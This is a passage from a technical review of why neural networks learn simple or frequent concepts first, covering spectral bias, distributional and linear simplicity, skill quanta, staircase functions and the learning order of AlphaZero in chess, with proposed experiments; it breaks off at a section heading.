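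The order also depends on the learning method. Xu and colleagues gave the same equation from physics to a neural network and to the Jacobi method, a classical procedure that improves a guess step by step. The network reduced its low-frequency errors first, whereas the Jacobi method started with the high-frequency ones. Networks also reduce low-frequency errors first when trained with quasi-Newton methods, which add information about the curvature of the loss to plain gradient descent, according to the review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025).

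### Why low frequencies are only sometimes simple

In the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, there is an exact account. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that training splits into independent directions, each with its own rate. Under idealised gradient descent on a squared error, the error $r_i$ along direction $i$ shrinks as

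$$r_i(t) = r_i(0)\, e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The rate $\lambda_i$ depends on the network's design and the inputs, but not on the labels. Signal strength sets $r_i(0)$, so it affects how long it takes to reach an absolute error but not how long it takes to remove a given fraction of the initial error. This agrees with what Rahaman and colleagues saw when they changed the amplitudes. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, slowly varying patterns have the highest rates.

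The order can change with the inputs. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias is really towards the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns along which the inputs vary most. In one example, a fixed layer first turns each input number into a set of waves with frequencies around a chosen value, and the network then learns frequencies close to that value before lower ones. The encoding of the input alone can therefore determine whether the slow or fast part of the same function is easier to learn.

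Network design and training procedure also affect the strength of the bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the bias as weaker with ReLU, whose sharp corners help a network represent functions that are not smooth. According to *Natural Spectral Fusion* (2025), strong data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, can make the learning of different frequencies overlap or depart from the usual order.

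In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the frequencies of the learned function overall while lowering them close to examples of each class, so a good classifier does not simply end up with the lowest possible frequencies.

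### Nearly linear functions

Tesauro suggested in 1995 that his backgammon network learned the linear part of its evaluation first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues measured this in image classifiers. At each point in training, they checked how much of a network's success could be explained by a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold.

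Comparing accuracies is not enough, because a network and a linear classifier can both be right 75% of the time on different pictures. The researchers used mutual information instead. $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that the network's answer $F$ reveals about the correct label $Y$. With two equally common labels and equally frequent errors on each, a network that is right 75% of the time reveals 0.19 bits. The part of this that a linear classifier with answer $L$ explains is

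$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

The last term is the information the network's answer adds about the label when the linear classifier's answer is already known. If the two always agree, this term is zero, and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. If both are right 75% of the time but make independent errors, their answers together give 0.33 bits of information about the label. The network then adds 0.14 bits to what the linear classifier provides, and $\mu$ is only 0.05 bits, or 24% of the network's performance.

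In one task, the network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When it first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. An artificial classifier that was just as accurate but made random errors explained 31%. The amount the linear classifier explained stayed about the same as the network continued to improve, which means the network had added to its linear solution without discarding it. The pattern was similar on other tasks, including one with digits.

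For this CIFAR-10 task, Nakkiran and colleagues had to choose among several equally good linear classifiers, and they picked the one that best matched the network at that point in training. This choice favours agreement, an advantage the random classifier did not have. Still, it is notable that any linear classifier fitted so well, since a network with many layers could have made its first progress in other ways.

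They also tried to extend the order beyond linear functions, using small convolutional networks to explain the progress of an 18-layer one. The share of its performance that each small network explained levelled off in turn, first for the shallowest and later for the deeper ones. A six-layer network explained 72% of the large network's performance when the two first performed equally well, compared with 40% for a random equivalent. The stages were less distinct than in the linear case. The researchers suggest that the number of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity. They say the right measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights, but a theory this flexible can be made to fit almost any order after the fact.

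Simplicity is also hard to separate from signal strength in linear functions, because a linear classifier combines direct correlations between inputs and labels. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks could classify each example by a linear feature or by a "3-slab" feature, where one class lies in a middle band and the other on both sides of it. The networks relied on the linear feature even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin. But if the bands are symmetrical, the 3-slab feature has no linear correlation with the label, so the linear feature is stronger by that measure as well as simpler.

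### Basic statistics of the data

A third definition of simplicity concerns which statistics of the data a network uses. The mean of a class of images is the average brightness at each pixel. The covariance records which pairs of pixels tend to be bright together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once and contain much of the information that makes a shape recognisable.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest consisted of random patterns that matched the mean and covariance of each class but looked nothing like photographs. The other two came from image generators of increasing quality. They trained copies of a network with the same starting weights on either the real images or one of the imitations, then tested every copy on real images.

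| Training images | How long test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Random patterns with the correct mean and covariance | About 50 steps |
| Images from a weaker generator | About 1,000 steps |
| Images from a stronger generator | About 2,000 steps |

For its first 50 steps, about an eighth of one pass through the data, the network apparently learned nothing useful from real photographs beyond their means and covariances. The researchers call this distributional simplicity bias. They found it in networks with very different designs and in one pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained network started with large, organised weights, which can completely remove the simple-to-complex learning order in a deep linear network.

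Equal accuracy does not prove that two networks rely on the same information, since they might classify different pictures correctly. The experiment also supports fewer stages than the name suggests. No distribution matches the first three orders of statistics without also having higher-order ones, so the researchers could not add one order at a time. They showed that networks learn means and covariances before higher-order statistics, but did not show that networks learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

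Distributional simplicity is different from the simplicity of a function. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron to separate two classes of points. Its boundary was a straight line throughout training, so the function never became more complex. But the direction of the line depended first on the classes' means, then on their covariances as well, and finally on higher-order statistics.

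*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reverses the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, the researchers changed images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class. For example, they could alter an aeroplane image to match the statistics of bird images, and a network that relied only on those statistics would classify it as a bird. After about 1,000 of its 65,000 training steps, one type of network chose the class that matched the statistics more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

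They also tested the networks on random patterns that had only the correct low-order statistics. Accuracy peaked first on patterns that matched only the statistics of individual pixels, and later and higher on patterns that also had the right covariances. Accuracy on both then declined, often to below chance. Network size had little effect on these curves. A theorem in the same paper extends the idea to text, where the frequencies of short token sequences take the place of means and covariances, which connects the idea to the n-gram phases of language models.

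This decline seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks keep their early linear solution, but the two tests measure different things. In ordinary photographs, the basic statistics and the shapes usually indicate the same class, so a network can switch to using shapes and still agree with the linear classifier. In the altered images, they indicate different classes or the shapes are missing, and the early solution no longer determines the network's answer. Continued agreement with a simple rule is therefore weak evidence that a network still uses it.

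*Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, notes that neither spectral nor distributional bias straightforwardly generalises the other. It raises the possibility that both are side effects of a bias towards frequent patterns. Many of the frequent patterns in natural data may also happen to be simple.

### Functions with low sensitivity

Another way to define simplicity is by how easily the output changes. For a yes/no function of several yes/no inputs, sensitivity is the number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all possible cases. Three functions of three inputs show the range:

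| Function | Average sensitivity | How often it agrees with the first input |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 1 | 100% |
| Take the majority | 1.5 | 75% |
| Parity (is the number of yeses odd?) | 3 | 50% |

If networks learn less sensitive functions first, they should learn to copy one input, then take the majority, then compute parity. But the other definitions of simplicity give nearly the same order, and so does signal strength. Parity matches each input only half the time, as it would by chance, and pairs of inputs are equally uninformative about it.

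Parity is hard for neural networks to learn, and researchers explain this in different ways. Xu and colleagues point to its high frequencies. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares two kinds of network on noisy parity problems, cites earlier theory that attributes the difficulty to a lack of simpler correlations to build on. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) formalizes a similar idea by measuring the gaps in a function's hierarchy, and links larger gaps to longer training. Because all these explanations predict that parity is hard, it is a poor test of which definition of simplicity is right. A better test would compare a function that has low sensitivity but weak correlations with one that has high sensitivity but strong correlations.

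### Different networks learn pictures in nearly the same order

Researchers can also study the order without defining simplicity, by recording when networks learn to classify each image. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet from different random weights. After each pass through the data, they calculated the share of copies that classified each image correctly.

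After a few passes through the training data, nearly all the copies classified the same images correctly and misclassified the rest. If the copies had learned independently, a typical image would have been classified correctly by some and misclassified by others. As training went on, images moved from the misclassified group to the correctly classified one. The researchers scored each image by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over the whole of training, so images learned earlier scored higher.

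| Networks compared with ResNet-50 | Correlation between image scores |
|---|---|
| Another group of ResNet-50 copies | 0.99 |
| DenseNet, a different design with similar accuracy | 0.97 |
| AlexNet, an older and much less accurate design | 0.87 |

The scores are averages over many networks, which reduces chance differences and raises the correlation. Each ResNet-50 group in the first row had 13 copies. If each copy departed from the common order independently, a correlation of 0.99 between the group averages corresponds to about 0.88 between two single copies, which is still very high.

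Hacohen and colleagues then found that the shared order was absent when they gave the images random labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. It was also absent or much weaker on some artificial datasets, including images of striped patches that varied in angle and colour. The shared order therefore does not come from gradient descent alone.

The learning order does not come from the images alone either. The researchers trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers (here linear ones), on CIFAR-10. The order in which it learned to classify the images correctly had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. An ordinary convolutional network, however, first learned roughly the same images as a version with its nonlinear operations removed, then went on to learn others. AdaBoost received each image as a plain list of pixels, whereas the linear networks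 still used convolutions. Even learners built from linear parts may differ in which images they learn easily.

The strongest evidence for a stable order in image classifiers comes from Hacohen and colleagues, but it concerns the order in which networks learn individual examples. It doesn't show which property of a picture the networks learned, and the researchers leave open why some pictures are easier. They found that the same picture could be easy in one dataset and hard in another. A network might classify a picture of a dog on grass correctly early in training because it has learned about dogs, or because it has learned that green backgrounds go with animals.

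### Coarse structure first in image generators

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. The layout appears in the early steps, and details such as texture appear in the later ones. This order occurs each time a trained model generates an image, so it is a separate matter from the order in which the model learns during training.

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), which develops a theory of how diffusion models train, cites experiments in which deep convolutional networks fitted the coarse parts of an image before the fine ones. Such networks are therefore poor at removing coarse noise, since they fit that noise early too.

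The coarse parts of a natural image also contain most of its variation. A network that reduces the largest errors first would therefore learn the coarse parts early, even without a bias towards smoothness. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rescaling the training images so that fine detail varies more than the coarse parts, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their waves. They could then check whether the network still learns the coarse parts first.

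### Whether the bias can change

Some evidence for simplicity bias concerns which functions networks favour rather than the order in which they learn them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the bias as present even before training. It cites Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. A network with this initial preference could still learn two concepts in either order.

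Simplicity can also depend on the amount of data instead of the training time. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. The best solution has the shortest total description, which includes the rule itself and whatever is needed to correct its errors on $n$ examples:

$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the rule} + n \times \text{correction per example}$$

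Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a complex rule takes 110 bits and needs 0.1. The simple rule gives the shorter total up to 250 examples, and the complex rule does beyond that. In the researchers' experiments, networks trained on more data moved from simple features to complex ones in the order this theory predicts. This order compares separate networks, each of which could have finished training, so it doesn't show the order in which a single network learns features. It does suggest that a concept a network never learns in one training run might appear in a run with more data.

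Researchers can change how strongly networks prefer simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* reports that Teney and colleagues trained networks with different degrees of this bias and found that it helped on image tasks. The paper qualifies the claim that the bias is helpful, and examines its role separately for different kinds of image task. *Sometimes less is more* mentions work from 2025 that designed activation functions (the nonlinear rules between layers) to make networks favour complex functions.

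These results count against treating simplicity bias as a law of neural networks. They don't yet show that the order of learning reverses, because a network that favours complex functions at the end of training can still have learned simple ones first. Repeating the ten-wave experiment on networks with the new activation functions would test this directly.

### A test of the two explanations in chess

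Material is simple and probably strongly correlated with the result of the game, so AlphaZero may learn it early for either reason. A simple concept that is only weakly correlated with the result would help separate the two explanations. One example is the bonus that many chess engines give for placing a piece on a good square.

For each type of piece $p$ and square $s$, let $x_{p,s}$ be 1 if the player has such a piece there, with 1 subtracted if the opponent has one on the corresponding square on the other side of the board. A linear evaluation is then

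$$V(x) = \sum_p \sum_s w_{p,s}\, x_{p,s}$$

A piece count gives each type of piece the same weight on every square, such as 3 for a knight. A piece-square table lets the weight vary by square, so a knight might be worth 3.2 in the centre and 2.7 in a corner. Both are linear functions of AlphaZero's input, but the table also contains positional knowledge about which squares are better for each piece.

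Mobility and king safety are not linear. In the made-up position near the start, for example, the pawn on a7 restricts Black's rook only because the rook is behind it, so a network has to consider the two pieces together.

The two explanations therefore make different predictions about when a network learns the bonus for a central knight. If only closeness to linear mattered, the network should learn the bonus at about the same time as material. If signal strength sets the order, it should learn the bonus later, because a slightly better square decides far fewer games than an extra piece. In the two-layer linear network, a signal with a tenth of material's strength would reach half its final size at 23τ, compared with 3.5τ for material.

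| Concept | Linear in the input | Likely link with the result | If simplicity alone sets the order | If strength alone sets the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Yes | Strong | Early | Early |
| Central knight bonus | Yes | Weak | Early | Late |
| Bonus for having both bishops | No | Weak | Late | Late |

To run the test, researchers could repeat the regression on AlphaZero's value head with the knight bonus added to the piece counts, using positions where both sides have the same number of knights. They would have to record when each concept's weight reaches a set fraction of its final value, because a fixed threshold would make a small bonus seem to be learned late. They would also have to measure each concept's strength at that stage of training, since the strengths in the table are only plausible guesses.

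If AlphaZero learned the knight bonus early, that would be strong evidence against an explanation based on strength alone. A late bonus would be harder to interpret, because a supporter of simplicity bias could reasonably argue that a table of square bonuses is less simple for this network than a piece count, even though both are linear. AlphaZero's convolutions apply the same weights at every square, which suits a count better than a table. A full table also needs about 300 separate values for the five types of piece other than the king, while a count needs five. Comparing the knight bonus with the bonus for having both bishops would partly avoid this problem. If researchers chose versions of the two with equal strength and the knight bonus came first, strength could not be the reason.

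The test could also change how researchers interpret the existing results for mobility. On an empty board, a knight can reach eight squares from the centre but only two from a corner, so part of mobility is a linear bonus for pieces on good squares. The small weight that mobility gained early in AlphaZero's training might reflect this linear part, and the network might have learned to recognise blocked pieces later.

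None of the AlphaZero studies described so far includes this test. Neither regression by McGrath and colleagues separates the value of a piece from the value of the square it stands on.

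## What the training data contribute: frequency, prerequisites and self-play

A network may learn a concept late because few training examples involve it, because it builds on something the network has not learned yet, or because self-play has not yet produced games in which it matters. These causes lie in the training data or in how a program generates them, so a change in either could change the order of learning even if the network, the optimiser and the concepts stayed the same.

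### Frequent skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that much of what a network learns consists of separate skills, which it either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta. Some reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first. They also assume that the share of examples that use skill number $k$ follows a power law:

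$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Take $\alpha = 1$, so that the shares fall as $1/k^2$, and suppose that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its share, as Michaud and colleagues suggest it may be. If the most common skill takes 1,000 steps, the others follow:

| Skill | Share of examples that use it | Steps to learn it | Examples that still need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
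| 1st | 61% | 1,000 | 39% |
| 2nd | 15% | 4,000 | 24% |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 9,000 | 17% |
| 10th | 0.61% | 100,000 | 5.8% |

In Michaud and colleagues' model, every skill arrives in a jump, but the later jumps are so small that the total loss looks smooth. They wanted to explain why loss falls predictably as networks and datasets grow, so they assumed the order of learning rather than deriving it from gradient descent.

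They tested it on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input has 100 random bits and a marker for the subtask, which is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd. The subtasks are equally complex and differ only in frequency, so simplicity can't explain which ones a network learns first. Networks with more data or more units learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Within a training run, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks.

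Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the learning curves for a simplified version of this task. If $R_k$ is how strongly the model's output reflects skill $k$, and $S$ is its full strength, then after $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right) e^{-2\eta\, p_k S T}}$$

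This is the same S-shaped curve that a mode follows in a two-layer linear network, except that here frequency sets the speed. In the linear network, weak modes also end up smaller than strong ones, but here all the skills reach the same final strength, so absolute and relative thresholds give the same order of learning.

In Nam and colleagues' experiment with five skills, the frequencies fell as $k^{-1.6}$. The equation implies that the second skill takes about three times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. A real network learns more slowly than the equation predicts because it must also learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues measured this delay in a network that learned a single skill. With that one correction, the equation predicted when all five skills would emerge in a two-layer network.

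The optimiser can change how far apart in training a network learns different skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. They used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to make rapid progress on it only after it had finished learning the common one.

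They explain this with a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. The common task has the larger gradient, so it determines almost every sign until the network has learned it. Then the common task's gradient shrinks, and the rare task determines the signs instead. In the same simplified model, the time plain gradient descent takes to learn the rare task grows in proportion to the task's rarity. AlphaZero was trained with a form of gradient descent closer to the plain kind, so large differences in frequency could have produced long gaps between the times it learned different concepts.

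### When skills are not independent

The main criticism of the quanta hypothesis is that it treats skills as independent. Liu and colleagues, who tested language models on 91 tasks, argue that it leaves out how skills depend on and combine with one another. They add that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, and that the quanta often don't match skills a person would recognise.

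Michaud and colleagues' own results support part of this criticism. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than just one. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, whereas each example in their artificial task needs exactly one. Chess is probably closer to language than to that task, since a single position can involve material, mobility and king safety at once.

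*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the model to training with a limited amount of text, on the grounds that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. Frequency can then determine whether a network learns a skill at all. If a network needs 1,000 different examples to learn a skill and the dataset contains 500, longer training won't teach it the skill.

### Frequent positions in board games

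*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) is the closest test of the frequency account for AlphaZero. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs of various sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of positions followed a power law, which also appeared when the players moved at random. The power law arises because games branch from the same starting position, so every game includes that position, while most later positions occur only once or twice.

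In Connect Four, the value head's error was lower on frequent positions than on rare ones. Frequent positions come early in the game, and a conventional solver takes far longer to solve them because more of the game remains. By this measure, the networks did better on the harder positions. This counts against simplicity as the explanation for the lower error, though a position that is hard for a solver to search need not have a complicated evaluation.

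The error rose smoothly from frequent positions to rare ones, without the sharp step that the quanta model predicts. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because positions aren't independent skills. They compared finished networks in Connect Four, so the result shows which positions the networks evaluated best, not which they learned first.

Neumann and Gros followed one large network as it trained on Oware, a game in which players capture pieces until few remain. Its error on positions late in the game fell throughout training, but its error on positions early in the game fell, levelled off and then rose. They propose that the results of late positions are nearly settled, while the correct value of an early position keeps changing as the players improve. A self-play network can therefore lose something it learned early in training, which a list of when each concept was first learned would not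 show.

A concept can also be common even if each position it appears in is rare. An extra rook matters in millions of chess positions, any one of which may never occur twice. To apply the frequency account to AlphaZero, researchers would have to count how often each concept affects the result in its training games, and no study described here has done so.

### Staircases

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists prerequisites as an alternative to frequency, and cites later work by Michaud and colleagues in which broad training supplied what a network needed to learn a narrow skill. The clearest mathematical example is the staircase function. It has many inputs $x_i$, each +1 or −1 at random, but the answer depends on only three of them:

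$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

The network has to learn which three inputs determine the answer. At first only $x_1$ stands out, because no other input is informative by itself. The average product of $x_1$ with the answer is 1, while for every other input it is 0.

Consider one hidden unit with small weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the three inputs. Ignoring constants that depend on the unit's nonlinear rule, the initial push from the gradient on each weight is roughly as follows:

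| Weight | Main push when the answer is $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | Push when the answer is $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 1 | $w_2w_3$ |
| $w_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_1w_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $w_1w_2$ | $w_1w_2$ |

With the staircase, $w_1$ grows straight away, which strengthens the push on $w_2$, and the growth of both strengthens the push on $w_3$. Without the first two terms, no weight can grow quickly until the other two have grown. If all three start at 0.01, the push on each is only 0.0001, which random variation between batches can easily hide when there are many irrelevant inputs.

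*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) introduced these functions and proved that certain networks can learn them efficiently by combining simple features into more complex ones. The proof uses an unusual training method that updates weights selectively. In experiments, a ResNet trained with ordinary gradient descent also learned staircase functions. AlphaZero's network is also a ResNet.

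A later paper, *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), gives a more exact condition for two-layer networks. It studies how many examples a network needs as the number of inputs $d$ grows. A number proportional to $d$ is enough for the staircase above, but not for $x_1x_2x_3$ alone. In general, for that many examples to be enough, it must be possible to order the function's terms so that each adds at most one new input. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ meets this condition, but $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3x_4$ adds two inputs at once. Some highly symmetrical functions meet the condition and are still hard to learn.

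*SGD learning on neural networks* extends this to functions with larger jumps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that a term has to add at once, when the terms are in the best possible order. The paper conjectures that training time grows roughly as

$$d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$$

The staircase has a leap of 1 and $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3. With 100 inputs, learning the product alone would therefore take about 100 times as long as learning the staircase, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks under extra technical conditions.

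The term $x_1x_2x_3$ has the same complexity, strength and frequency in both functions, which differ only in whether the simpler terms are present. The comparison is therefore much better evidence for prerequisites than the timing of skills in language models. In those models, composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their components, but may not have depended on them.

The theory also assumes that inputs are independent and equally often +1 and −1, which isn't true of chess positions. If each input were +1 three-quarters of the time, $x_1x_2x_3$ would have a covariance of about 0.19 with each of its inputs, so the network would have a first step toward learning the product even without the staircase. Uneven data may often provide such steps, which would make strict prerequisites less common in practice than in the theory.

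### Whether material is a prerequisite in chess

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero began to play standard openings once it had learned "enough" about piece values for good openings to give it a tangible advantage. They did not test this explanation, which could be true in two ways.

The network could use piece values to assess king safety. To evaluate an attack that sacrifices a knight, for example, it has to compare the danger to the king with the value of the lost piece. The knight's value is then like an early term in a staircase. But many assessments of king safety don't require piece values. Checkmate ends the game regardless of material, so even near-random games contain evidence that exposing the king is dangerous.

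Learning piece values could also matter because it changes the self-play games the network trains on. If both players keep giving away pieces, a small advantage from the opening has almost no effect on the result, so training does little to make the value head score it highly. Once the players stop making such mistakes, the same advantage starts to decide games. McGrath and colleagues' phrase about a tangible advantage fits this explanation better. In this case, the network could represent good openings from the start, but the training data would not yet favour them.

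Training on a fixed collection of games between strong players would remove the second kind of dependence but not the first. Kramnik's reading of AlphaZero's matches can't separate the two, because the checkpoints that misjudged material also played the games.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's training begins with a buffer of a million positions from games that the untrained network plays against itself. At 30 positions per game, this takes at least 30,000 games. Each training step uses 4,096 positions, so fewer than 250 steps use as many positions as the buffer holds. McGrath and colleagues say the network starts to learn from these random games which moves are legal. New games then replace the old ones in the buffer.

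The program updates the copy of the network that plays the games only once every 1,000 steps, so the untrained network keeps playing the games well after the first buffer has run out. The playing copy had changed about 16 times by about 16,000 steps, when material began to matter in AlphaZero's evaluations, and 25 times by 25,000 steps, when standard openings began to spread. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the end of the random games did not trigger the change in openings. They also note that updating the playing copy more or less often would change the timing.

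The playing copy runs 800 simulations of possible continuations to choose each move. The program adds noise to the network's move probabilities and picks the early moves of each game partly at random, so that the games differ. In 80% of games, a player resigns if its expected score falls to 5% or less.

Resignation gives the network some influence over its own training data. If an early network underestimates its chances after losing a queen, it may resign a game it could have saved, and the recorded loss reinforces the error. The remaining 20% of games, which the program plays to the end, can correct this. McGrath and colleagues don't report whether resignation affected when material gained weight, but researchers could test this by training a network without it.

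The learning rate starts at 0.2, and the program divides it by ten after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. Material, king safety, threats and mobility all gained influence before the first cut, so the cuts can't explain their order. The cuts may have contributed to some later changes. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers, and piece values approached the conventional ones only after 128,000. A lower learning rate makes the weights fluctuate less, which could help a network settle small differences such as the exact value of a knight. Moving the first cut to 200,000 steps would show whether these changes then happen later too.

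### Search depth

McGrath and colleagues offer an explanation for Kramnik's impression that tactics came before positional skill. An untrained network gives all moves similar probabilities, so the search spreads its simulations thinly and can't look far ahead. It can find a move that wins a piece at once, but not one that improves a knight's position and brings a benefit 20 moves later. As the network learns to give bad moves lower probabilities, the search goes deeper and can find moves with slower benefits.

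A network that narrows the choice of moves lets 800 simulations reach about three times as far ahead. With 30 legal moves on each turn, there are 900 ways to play a move and a reply, so 800 simulations don't quite cover two turns. If the network narrows the choice to three moves per turn, there are 729 ways to play six turns, and 800 simulations are enough to cover them. This calculation is rough because real searches don't spread their simulations evenly.

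The policy head learns to copy the search, so a better search improves the policy head, which in turn improves the search. In Hex, the search passed behavioural tests before the policy head could, as we would expect if the policy head learns from the search.

However, the account explains little about why material came first. Search can detect checkmate from the rules, but nothing in the rules makes a capture valuable. Search will not generally favour winning a rook unless the value head already gives higher values to positions with more pieces. The value head must therefore learn much of this from game results. It can probably do so because the side with more pieces has more ways to give checkmate, even in poorly played games.

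The matches that McGrath and colleagues played from tactical and positional openings don't support the account either. Each comparison used 1,000 games per set of openings, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger of the two Elo gaps if the games were independent. But the detailed results point to draws:

| Versions compared | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Later version's share of decisive games |
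|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 95% |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 91% |

When draws are excluded, the later version was more dominant in the positional openings, the opposite of what the Elo figures suggest. A better test would be to train separate networks with 100, 800 and 3,200 simulations per move. If shallow search delays positional skill, the gap between tactical and positional skills should shrink with more simulations.

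### Which part of a value function comes first

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions, and the target it uses can impose an order on what it learns. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) compares two targets. In Monte Carlo learning, the program's estimate of a position's value moves towards the final result. In temporal-difference learning, which Tesauro used for backgammon, the estimate moves towards the program's own evaluation of the next position.

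They first consider a table that stores a separate value for every position. They split its errors into parts, each with a number $\kappa_i$ that describes how the part changes from one position to the next. It is close to 1 for a part that stays the same and close to −1 for one that keeps reversing. Over time $t$, the error $e_i$ in each part shrinks as

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-t} \ \text{(Monte Carlo)}, \qquad e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-(1-\gamma\kappa_i)t} \ \text{(temporal difference)}$$

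Here $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, temporal-difference learning is 19 times as fast at correcting a part that reverses every move as it is at correcting a part that never changes. Monte Carlo learning corrects both at the same rate.

In chess, a material lead usually lasts for many moves, while a threat may disappear after one. A table trained by temporal differences could therefore learn the effect of threats before that of material, whereas AlphaZero learns material first. AlphaZero's value head learns from game results, which is closer to the Monte Carlo case, so this reversal should not occur. But the Monte Carlo equation produces no order by itself, so if it describes AlphaZero's target well, the order has to come from the network or from the changing games.

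A neural network also differs from a table because changing its value for one position changes its values for others. Lyle and colleagues note that networks tend to favour smooth functions, which works against the tendency of temporal-difference learning to learn the rapidly changing parts of the value function early. This may be why TD-Gammon still learned simple concepts first. In their experiments on Atari games, networks trained by temporal differences became worse at generalising between situations when rewards were frequent. That is consistent with learning the rapidly changing parts early, but it doesn't directly show when the networks learned any particular concept.

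Later theory has not filled this gap. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) restates the result for the tabular case. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a learner that uses fixed features to evaluate a fixed policy, whereas AlphaZero's features and policy both change during training.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers could separate the effect of self-play from those of frequency and prerequisites by storing all the games from one AlphaZero run and using them to train two new networks, one on the games in their original order and the other on the same games in random order. Both networks would learn from the same positions and results, and neither would influence the games. If material still gained weight long before king safety in the shuffled run, the gradual improvement of the games could not explain that order.

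Two further changes to the shuffled data would help to distinguish the effect of frequency from that of prerequisites. The first is to include more positions in which material is level and one king is exposed. The second is to remove all positions with unequal material while keeping the batch size the same.

| Change to the shuffled games | If frequency sets the order | If king safety needs piece values |
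|---|---|---|
| More exposed kings with level material | King safety comes earlier | King safety still waits for material |
| No positions with unequal material | King safety comes no later | King safety comes later or remains poor |

The second change is more informative because the two explanations predict opposite effects. However, a network might still learn piece values from positions where, for example, one side has a rook and the other has a bishop and two pawns, so researchers would have to use the regression on piece counts to check that it had not.

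Reweighting chess positions in this way is practical. Neumann and Gros describe an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on annotated human games, choosing positions either in proportion to how often they occurred or with an equal chance for every distinct position. The networks trained with equal chances solved chess puzzles noticeably better. The experiment measured performance, so researchers would need to run the same tests on checkpoints from both kinds of training to learn whether the order of learning changed too.

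## Changing the order and using it

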